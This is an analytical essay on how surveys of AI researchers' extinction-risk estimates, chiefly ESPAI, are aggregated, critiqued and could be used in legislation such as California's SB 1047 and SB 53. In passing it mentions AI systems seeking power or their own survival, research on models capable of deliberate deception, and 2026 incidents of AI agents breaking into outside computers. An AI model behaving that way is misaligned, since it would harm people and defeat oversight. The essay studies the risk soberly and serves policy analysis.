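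Estimates vary even more widely on lists of famous people's views. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has one that runs from below 0.01 percent, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But the people on such lists are often answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent examples. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50 percent had no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not agree to slow down. An average of these three numbers would be meaningless. ESPAI's spread is better evidence of real disagreement because its respondents answered the same few questions.

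Some of the disagreement may come from two opposed views of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarizes a survey by Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) According to that summary, one camp of experts sees AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and part of their disagreement reflects how much of the safety literature each expert has encountered.

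A median can describe two camps poorly. Suppose 49 of 100 researchers answer 0.1 percent, 49 answer 50 percent and two answer 5 percent. The median is 5 percent, a view only two of them hold. If those two changed their answers to 50 percent, the median would jump to 50 percent. ESPAI's respondents are not that polarised, but the doubling of the median on the general question between 2023 and 2024 was the same effect on a smaller scale.

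### Three averages of the same seven answers

In a made-up survey, seven researchers give these probabilities of extinction, in percent: 0.0001, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 25 and 80. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers, 121.1, divided by seven, or 17.3 percent.

A third summary is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80 percent becomes 4, 25 percent becomes one-third, and 0.0001 percent becomes about one-millionth. Multiplying the seven odds gives roughly 8 in 100 trillion, and the seventh root is 0.0134, which converts back to a probability of about 1.3 percent.

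The same seven people's answers therefore give a risk of 1.3, 5 or 17.3 percent. The table shows how each figure changes when one person gives a different answer.

| Change to one answer | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001 becomes 0.01 | 5% | 17.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.0001 becomes 0 | 5% | 17.3% | 0% |
| 5 becomes 2 | 2% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| 80 becomes 99.9 | 5% | 20.1% | 2.9% |

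A few extreme answers have little effect on the median because it depends only on the middle of the ranked answers, so it also doesn't reflect how extreme they are. If the researchers who answered 10, 25 and 80 had all answered 99, the median would still be 5.

The mean is appropriate if a legislature thinks one of the seven people is right but has no idea which. Each then has a one-in-seven chance of being right, and the overall probability of extinction is the average of their estimates. The drawback is that the highest answers largely determine the mean. In the example, the person who said 80 accounts for about two-thirds of the total, while whether the most sceptical person meant one in a million or one in a billion barely affects the mean.

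The geometric mean of odds treats the step from one in a million to one in ten thousand as equal to the step from 1 percent to 50 percent, because the odds rise about a hundredfold in both. This suits a group whose members each have some idea of the right order of magnitude but miss it by some multiple, with as many too high as too low. Conveniently, if everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the group's odds also double, which is not generally true of the mean of their probabilities. However, a single answer of zero makes the result zero, no matter how many people disagree.

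That weakness is serious for ESPAI. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace says she would not be surprised if many of the respondents who entered 0 or 1 percent really meant a tiny fraction of a percent. She adds, correctly, that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean. But it matters for the geometric mean of odds. Suppose a tenth of respondents entered 0 and an analyst has to replace those zeros. Using one in a million instead of one in a thousand would halve the group's odds. If a developer's expert reported a low figure calculated this way, the figure would partly depend on the analyst's choice of replacement.

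Bates makes the best argument for the lower figure in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about AI forecasts. He estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in a chain of conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. In his model, it is more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

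A state could accept that claim and still prefer the mean. Suppose nine of ten equally likely worlds carry a 0.1 percent risk and the tenth carries 50 percent. We probably live in one of the low-risk worlds, but because nobody knows which world is ours, the chance of catastrophe is 5.1 percent. If a legislature needs a number to weigh the harm it might prevent, it needs this mean rather than the median.

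No record of past extinctions can show which average is closest to the true risk, so neither side has a neutral reason to insist on the one it prefers. A state is better off reporting shares of respondents, such as the 51 percent who gave a probability of at least 10 percent, because they do not depend on which average is used.

### Sampling error and shared error

With 1,489 answers, chance would typically move a share near 50 percent by up to about 2.5 points in either direction. Ten times as many respondents would cut that to less than 1 point. The margin doesn't measure whether researchers as a group are right. If every researcher on AI Impacts' list had replied, there would be no sampling error, but the estimate of extinction risk could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

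A group's combined estimate is sometimes more accurate than its members' individual estimates. In 1906 visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth, England, guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, within 1 percent of the actual 1,198. The median was accurate because the visitors could see the ox, some of them traded in cattle, and some guessed too high while others guessed too low. Grace relies on the same possibility when she writes that ESPAI's answers vary so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate, but that this doesn't show whether their combined judgment is good. She is correct, but her point gives a court no reason to think the combined judgment is good. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is, because researchers may share the same biases, and averaging does not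 remove an error that everyone makes.

Close agreement among answers can be weak evidence that they are accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered ESPAI's general question. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the human researchers'. That narrower range is not a good reason to trust the models more than the researchers, because developers train these models on much of the same text, probably including news stories about ESPAI, so the 241 answers may amount to a handful of independent ones. Researchers read each other's work too, but their wide disagreement suggests that they copy each other much less.

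### Reference classes, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI, because these estimates have no basis and a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, but they consider three things that could justify a forecast and reject each of them for AI.

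Past experience is one basis for estimating a risk. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always involves judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the central unknowns, whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people will lose control of it. Even *The Economics of p(doom)*, which models the danger, describes the risk as having no precedents or close analogies.

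A forecast can also rest on a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones, though nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory connects computing power to the loss of human control. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need from comparisons with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether humans would keep control of it.

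The remaining test is the forecaster's track record, which is how superforecasters earn trust on elections and wars, but a person who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could also have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who predict different sets of events. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. They calculate that a judge would need about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

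Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters in the thought experiment predict different events, and only one event in a hundred is rare enough for their habits to differ. If both predicted the same events, and the tester picked only events with a true chance below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough under the first rule. Insurers and weather services could supply that many, so it is possible to test whether someone exaggerates the chance of rare events in general. But skill at forecasting hailstorms would not establish skill at forecasting human extinction, and this is a stronger part of their objection than the arithmetic.

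Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist outside the forecasting debate, raises a similar complaint. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety researcher who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Anyone can check the claim that half of ESPAI's respondents gave at least 10 percent by recounting the answers or repeating the survey, but the claim that the risk is 10 percent is compatible with both extinction and survival, so neither outcome could falsify it.

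Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasters mostly overestimate the risk. They write that claiming a high probability of doom has become a way to signal membership in some circles, and that published medians can anchor later forecasts. Anchoring could have affected ESPAI, since its 2024 respondents could have seen two years of headlines about 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to weigh the reasons people might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development would increase it.

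### Whether policy can do without guesses

The essay criticizes ESPAI, arguing that "simply surveying a bunch of researchers and presenting aggregate numbers is misinformative". Grace's FAQ gives two replies to this kind of criticism.

One is that even poor guesses can correct a false belief. The survey shows that some AI researchers worry about extinction. People have often assumed that none do, which would be a good reason for the public to relax. Breezy Scroll, a news site, reports her view that the percentage matters less than how many researchers think the risk is more than tiny.

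Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. If estimates are only a way to signal that some experts think the danger is significant, they write, "so be it". They doubt that numbers do this well, citing Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They would prefer a plain sentence such as the 2023 public statement on extinction risk, although they disagree with it. But a signed statement records only the people who signed. ESPAI also includes researchers who gave low answers, so a legislature can learn from it roughly how common the worry is among those who replied.

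Grace also replies that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future". A legislature acts on a guess about how serious the danger is whether it regulates AI or leaves it alone. She argues that a large number of fairly well-informed people will often guess better than whoever happens to be making the decision. She calls the figures rough estimates and says that the better response is often urgent, dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact numbers. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes a similar caution from the 2023 paper, that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

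Some guessing about AI risk is unavoidable, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, does it openly. He told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. Legislatures can often act without an exact number, though. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are sensible across a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. A duty to publish safety procedures might meet that standard, since it places little burden on developers and has other uses. A ban on large training runs would not, because it makes sense only if the danger is fairly high. The more burdensome a law is, the more its defenders need an accurate estimate, and the replies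 to Grace's survey don't give them one.

### Testing the experts first

A legislature that wants a better estimate could commission structured expert elicitation, in which researchers follow a fixed procedure to collect and combine expert judgments. In the Delphi method, the simplest common version, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds.

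*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 international experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. With pragmatic mitigations in place, only five stayed above 10 percent. A state would value that comparison, because ESPAI has no question about whether precautions would work. But the study wouldn't support a finding about extinction, because its examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack might cause losses that large. Participants in a Delphi study can also revise their answers after seeing the group's, which doesn't show that the revised answers are better, since people may simply be moving toward the crowd.

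Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing experts before relying on their estimates. Each expert answers calibration questions, often ten or more, from the same field as the real question. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

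The organisers then calculate two scores. The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated ranges. An expert who answers ten questions should miss about once. If her ranges were well calibrated, she would miss four or more only about one time in eighty, so that many misses would earn her a bad score. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ones. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight in the final answer, and experts with very poor calibration can receive no weight.

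Engineers and scientists have used the method on nuclear reactor accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2017, holding back some calibration questions to test the results. In 26 of the studies, weighting experts by performance did better than giving each an equal say, as ESPAI does, on a measure that combined accuracy with precision.

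The obstacle for AI is finding calibration questions that resemble extinction. Many questions about AI progress now have answers, and using them would change the weights. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Weights based on those results would move the tournament's combined estimate away from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and toward the AI experts' 3 percent. They would also favour executives whose companies profit from excitement about AI, which is a good reason not to apply them mechanically. Predicting how fast AI will improve is also a different skill from predicting whether it will kill everyone, so Narayanan and Kapoor, who approve of forecasting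 AI milestones, would reject inferring one skill from the other.

As TIME reports, the 2023 respondents forecast when AI would manage 39 tasks, such as building a website that processes payments. AI systems can probably do several of these by now, so AI Impacts could check whether the respondents with more accurate forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. Each person saw only some of the questions, so individual scores would be rough, but comparing large groups might be informative. If the more accurate forecasters were less worried, the developer would have a much better argument than it has now.

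A more careful survey could also divide the problem into steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four components and says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts to estimate them. Separate estimates would show a judge which step the experts disagree about, which a single percentage does not.

### Which sentences the answers support

Press coverage of the 2023 wave gives legislative drafters both good and bad examples. TIME wrote that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe outcomes. That wording describes what respondents answered and keeps the "at least". Gizmodo wrote that the survey "says there’s a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording presents a median belief as a fact, omits disempowerment, and adds a loss of control that the 5 percent question did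 not mention.

Academic writers make mistakes too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that in ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will exceed human performance, the median expert answered 2061 and "10% answered 2026". The 10 percent is almost certainly a probability rather than a share of experts, since the 2016 wave's combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of human-level machines by about 2026.

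| Sentence | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| "In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI." | Yes, if the finding adds that the question assumed HLMI would exist |
| "In 2024, more than half of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment." | Yes, since 51 percent gave at least 10 |
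| "More than half of AI researchers give at least a 5 percent chance." | Only if the researchers who did not reply hold similar views |
| "Respondents' estimates varied widely, and a quarter gave 25 percent or more." | Yes, for 2024 |
| "Researchers agree that the risk is about 10 percent." | No, because few share that estimate and many are far from it |
| "One researcher in ten expects human extinction." | No, because the 10 percent is a probability and not a share of people |
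| "The risk of extinction is 5 percent." | No |

The second of these is probably the most useful to a state because it concerns the direct question, it would still be true if the median fell considerably, and a developer could not refute it by pointing to researchers who answered zero.

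## Whether AI researchers count as experts on extinction

Survey answers, even when reported accurately, help to prove a danger only if the researchers know something about it. A developer would argue that they do not. Publishing at a machine-learning conference shows that a person can build AI systems, but whether AI could kill everyone depends on much else, including biology, war and what governments do. Few of the people who answered ESPAI had studied the question. A judge applying Rule 702 to an expert witness would take all of these points seriously.

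In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and her co-authors concede that their survey respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape AI's future. They also cite research in which specialists forecast badly in their own subjects. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

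### The parts of the question that researchers know

Uncontrolled AI could cause extinction only if someone built a very capable system, people lost control of it, and the result killed everyone. Machine-learning researchers know a lot about the first step, something about the second, and probably no more than other well-read people about the third.

Some ESPAI questions concern technical matters closer to the respondents' own work than extinction is. The 2023 survey summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Asked whether users in 2028 would be able to learn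 the true reasons for an AI system's choices, 61 percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Because these answers are closer to the respondents' work, they could be more useful than the extinction medians to a state defending a duty to test models.

The developer could also use these results. The team listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. The typical researcher therefore doubted the technical claim that matters most to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction, though less than an even chance can still be a large chance, and respondents disagreed widely.

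For the third step, the developer might say that the state should have asked people who study mass death. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median of 2 percent for extinction by AI before 2100, compared with 3 percent among the AI experts. The 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole gave 4.75 percent. These groups are tiny, and people who join a tournament about existential risk are not a random sample of their professions. Still, the developer can't assume that experts in weapons and epidemics would have dismissed the AI researchers' estimates.

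Other pollsters recruit more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that ESPAI leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Including those conferences would add people who study AI's effects on society, but nobody knows whether they would give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

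### Too little thought or too much

Only 10.3 percent of respondents in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The state can cite this figure as evidence that most respondents were not campaigners, while the developer can cite it, along with the 7.6 percent who had thought that much about when such machines might arrive, as evidence that respondents had barely considered the question.

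This is a problem for the state because courts want jurors who have not made up their minds and expert witnesses who have studied the subject, and the state would be presenting the same people as both. The respondents least likely to be suspected of activism are those who had thought about the subject a little or very little, and the questionnaire illustrated "very little" with the words "I can't remember thinking about this." Their median of 5 percent is some evidence that activism did not drive the survey's results, but a judge could reasonably doubt the value of a person's first guess about human extinction.

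More than 10.3 percent of respondents had considered opinions on the subject. That figure counts only those who had thought about it "a great deal", which AI Impacts explains in its FAQ meant that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. The next answer down, "a lot", meant they had thought about it enough to have their own views. The state can also offer both groups' estimates, since the median is at least 5 percent whichever group a judge prefers, though the group that had thought more may include people who took up the subject because they were worried about it.

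The same problem is greater with specialists in AI safety. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, which is at least twice ESPAI's 2023 median for a whole century. (The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which is much shorter, so a lawyer should quote the body of the article.) Hubinger has studied the risk far more than a typical ESPAI respondent has, but people who consider extinction impossible seldom make a career of preventing it. Fire-safety engineers are self-selected in the same way, but anyone can compare their estimates with the number of fires, which can't be done for human extinction.

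### Familiarity with safety research

Severin Field, then a fellow on an AI safety programme in Cambridge, tried to measure how much AI experts know about the arguments for worrying about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew several ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

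One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to seek certain other things, such as its own survival, because they would help it reach that goal. Sixty-three percent said they had at most heard of it. Fifty-eight percent said the same of scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, as did a third for the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values.

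The developer could use these figures to show that many AI researchers don't know the arguments, but should not copy the abstract, which gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well.

The state would point to Field's finding that the people who knew least about AI safety concepts also worried least. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of those who were not. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, a poll of ordinary AI researchers understates the concern that well-informed ones would report.

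Field's data are too weak to establish that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was -0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Worried people may also read more about what worries them. Field tested knowledge of ideas from a literature written mostly by people who take the danger seriously, and he did not test knowledge of the critics' arguments. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that paid for his study. Probably only seven of them responded to the nine statements, since every average he reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh.

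Field also tested more directly whether ignorance causes scepticism, by randomly giving each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely moved, and he found no statistically significant difference between the readings. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's clear explanation, which was one of the readings, should have had some effect. However, each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past it, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

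Both sides could quote the survey's main results. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks.

### Checking the dated forecasts

Researchers would have a better claim to foresee extinction if they had shown that they can foresee progress in AI. ESPAI's 39 dated tasks make a rough check possible. In 2023 the team collected about 250 estimates for each one, and the combined forecasts gave all but six at least an even chance within ten years. For 2028, the abstract of the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* names three:

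- building a website that processes payments, from scratch;
- producing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician;
- downloading an open language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for some purpose) without human help.

AI systems can probably do all three by late 2026, although nobody seems to have tested them against the survey's exact descriptions. Success two years early would not by itself make the forecasts wrong, because an event with an even chance of happening by 2028 should happen before then about half the time. The forecasts would be shown to be wrong only if AI systems could do most of the 39 tasks well before the predicted dates.

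The forecasts about mathematics look worse. Respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could prove theorems worthy of top journals or solve a long-standing open problem. In September 2026 the L.A. Times reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6 to show AI's progress in the field. ESPAI's descriptions require an AI to produce publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", or to solve a famous problem without further human input, so mathematicians may dispute whether any system has met them. But AI is much closer to meeting them than the forecasts implied.

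This kind of check is biased towards finding that researchers' forecasts were too late. The team defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A working system therefore proves a late forecast wrong, but the lack of one doesn't prove an early forecast wrong, because perhaps no laboratory tried.

Researchers have sometimes expected faster progress than their successors did. The team first asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, and later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. The 2016 respondents also gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2025. That year passed without it, but they had put a 90 percent chance on that outcome, so the result is hardly a test of their forecasting skill.

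The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives more recent forecasts of how long a software task the best AI system can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey nearly over, the testing organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements, so the starting point was changing while people were still answering. In a separate 2026 report, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

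A state would want to argue that people who underestimate AI's progress must also underestimate its danger. The institute's panel gives this some support, since its experts saw a much higher risk of catastrophe if progress is fast, but that shows only that the experts believe faster progress is more dangerous.

Other results from the same institute weaken the state's argument. The median superforecaster chose 2028 as the year AI would manage eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, and the median expert chose 2030. Yet in the same spring, the superforecasters gave a lower chance of catastrophe than the experts did. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's respondents also brought their date for HLMI closer while their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. Better forecasts of capability would improve only one input to an estimate of extinction risk.

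### Answers that a developer would quote

A developer who argues that AI researchers are not experts on extinction will be tempted to quote them on other subjects. The most likely choices are two results from the 2023 ESPAI, in which 55 percent of respondents attributed people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding (down from 59 percent in 2022) and 68 percent thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. A 2023 poll by the research firm Generation Lab also found that 72 percent of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up.

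The 68 percent is a poor choice for the developer because it comes from the HLMI question, which also produced the 5 percent median for extremely bad outcomes. A judge who thinks AI researchers can't tell whether advanced AI will destroy humanity should also discount their views on whether it will be good for humanity. The professors' optimism has the same weakness. It is also compatible with worry, since a person can be optimistic about an operation with a 5 percent death rate.

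The 55 percent figure is more credible, because AI researchers are well placed to notice whether the public misunderstands AI research. The developer can say without contradiction that they know their own field but don't know the future of the species. But the question was about people's concerns in general, not extinction specifically.

### Who paid for the survey

Scientific American reported that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, in addition to the grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, and many of its supporters regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's efforts to raise awareness of AI risk, told the magazine that a growing number of people were reconsidering whether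 the movement should set the agenda for AI regulation. The developer would say that an organisation with these funders was bound to ask about extinction.

Grace told the magazine that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she adds that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to respondents, with about 2,000 people sent $50 each, or about $100,000 in total. She points out that it would be odd to spend that much on reducing bias to please a funder who wanted bias.

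That is a good answer to an accusation of dishonesty but a weaker one to the milder complaint, because a funder who picks researchers with similar interests doesn't need to influence them. Sponsorship probably affects a survey's questions more than its answers. A survey with other sponsors might have had one question about extinction and ten about jobs. Dietterich, who refused to take part, made a similar point when he said that the survey focused on how much to worry when it should have focused on analyzing each risk carefully.

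The survey's questions and results are some evidence that it was not slanted. A team that wanted only to alarm people would have had no reason to ask whether the public's fears rest on misunderstanding, or to report that the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes had fallen by a third in a year. The state could also point out that the developer will pay its own experts.

The publicly funded UCL survey can't show how much the sponsor mattered, because its questions differed from ESPAI's. A legislature worried about sponsorship could pay a university with no position on AI risk to put ESPAI's exact questions to a new random sample from the same population of researchers.

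## What the survey numbers can and cannot justify in law

Legislators have made almost no use of ESPAI. The staff who analysed California's SB 1047, the 2024 forerunner of SB 53, cited open letters and famous scientists, as did the drafters of a federal bill to halt data-centre construction. No citation of the survey has come to light in the records of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, although a witness may have mentioned it at a hearing. There are no legislative paraphrases of ESPAI to check, but the evidence lawmakers cited instead shows where the survey could have helped them.

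### What lawmakers cited instead

SB 1047 would have made developers test the largest models for dangerous capabilities. Its June 2024 version barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the threats were "imagined" and had "no basis in reality". California Senate Judiciary Committee staff replied in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for an April hearing, that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said the opposite. They quoted a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the same year, and endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They cited no survey of researchers, although AI Impacts had published the results of its 2023 survey in January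 2024.

ESPAI would have been a better answer to that objection, because it also covers researchers who would not have signed such a letter. Staff could have added that 58 percent of the 2,704 researchers who answered the HLMI question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

The paraphrases that staff did write were loose in places. The Senate analysis describes the 2023 statement as highlighting the risk from "unethical AI development", but the statement doesn't mention ethics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter from AI company insiders, which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees, although the letter's first line refers to "frontier AI companies" in the plural. These slips are minor, but ESPAI's results are easier to misstate because they come with conditions and thresholds.

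Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based" analysis of the most advanced models, according to Senator Wiener's office. A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) still introduced the danger as one that "many experts have warned of". A New York State Senate release backing the RAISE Act claimed a "growing consensus among experts" that the time for addressing severe risks may soon run out. ESPAI cannot support that claim because it has no question about when governments must act. The American Innovators Network, which opposes the act, calls it premature regulation based on "hypothetical harms" in its campaign leaflet *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*.

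In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the Senate in March 2026, has the most detailed findings. It quotes one probability of extinction, Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance". That is one person's estimate, and Hinton has also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. The findings also list Mark Zuckerberg's construction of a very large data centre in Louisiana among warnings of catastrophe, although it isn't a warning. A court would probably overlook this mistake in a bill about construction, but a developer could use it to criticise the bill.

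More recently, according to Common Dreams, Sanders seized on a warning by Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as proof that the people building the technology admit its dangers. Others have cited public opinion. When five senators introduced a bill on extreme AI risks in 2024, the advocacy group ARI promoted it with a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's negative effects.

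The federal record also contains expert opinion that a developer could use. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, a statement to a Senate forum on AI, the computer scientist Andrew Ng described fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped". A search of that record for surveys may also turn up literature reviews. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites a 2020 "survey on existential risk scenarios", which seems to be a literature review and not a poll.

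### What a state would have to prove

A state defending a frontier AI law under the *Turner* test must show that the danger is more than conjecture, that it is large enough to matter, and that the law would reduce it. ESPAI provides considerable support for the first point, a little for the second, and none for the third.

A developer who says that the threat has no basis in reality is partly making a claim about what informed people think, and ESPAI contradicts that claim. In 2023, about 1,030 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. But a widely shared view can still be conjecture, and the respondents did not have to give reasons. A state also needs evidence of how the harm could happen, such as the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computers. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Representative Sherman's office, takes this approach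 for a federal bill, citing research published in *Nature* on models capable of deliberate deception.

The survey's medians depend too much on question wording and on who replied to be strong evidence of how large the danger is. But a state can infer from them, without relying on the exact figure, that researchers should consider the harms SB 53 covers at least as likely as extinction. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance should give such an incident at least the same chance. The inference is rough, because ESPAI's direct questions also cover disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and because most versions had no deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about smaller disasters, on which the experts' median was 62 percent,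 would be better evidence for this purpose.

The debate over SB 1047 shows how little an extinction estimate helps lawmakers choose a remedy. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A coalition of industry associations argued that smaller models could be much more dangerous than larger ones. Assembly staff admitted that models of the size covered "may end up being completely harmless" within a few years. They also doubted the bill's rule for retrained models, which held the original developer responsible until someone had added nearly a third more computing power. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 training examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. A legislator could believe the risk of extinction is 10 percent or 0.1 percent and still not know whether the threshold was in the right place.

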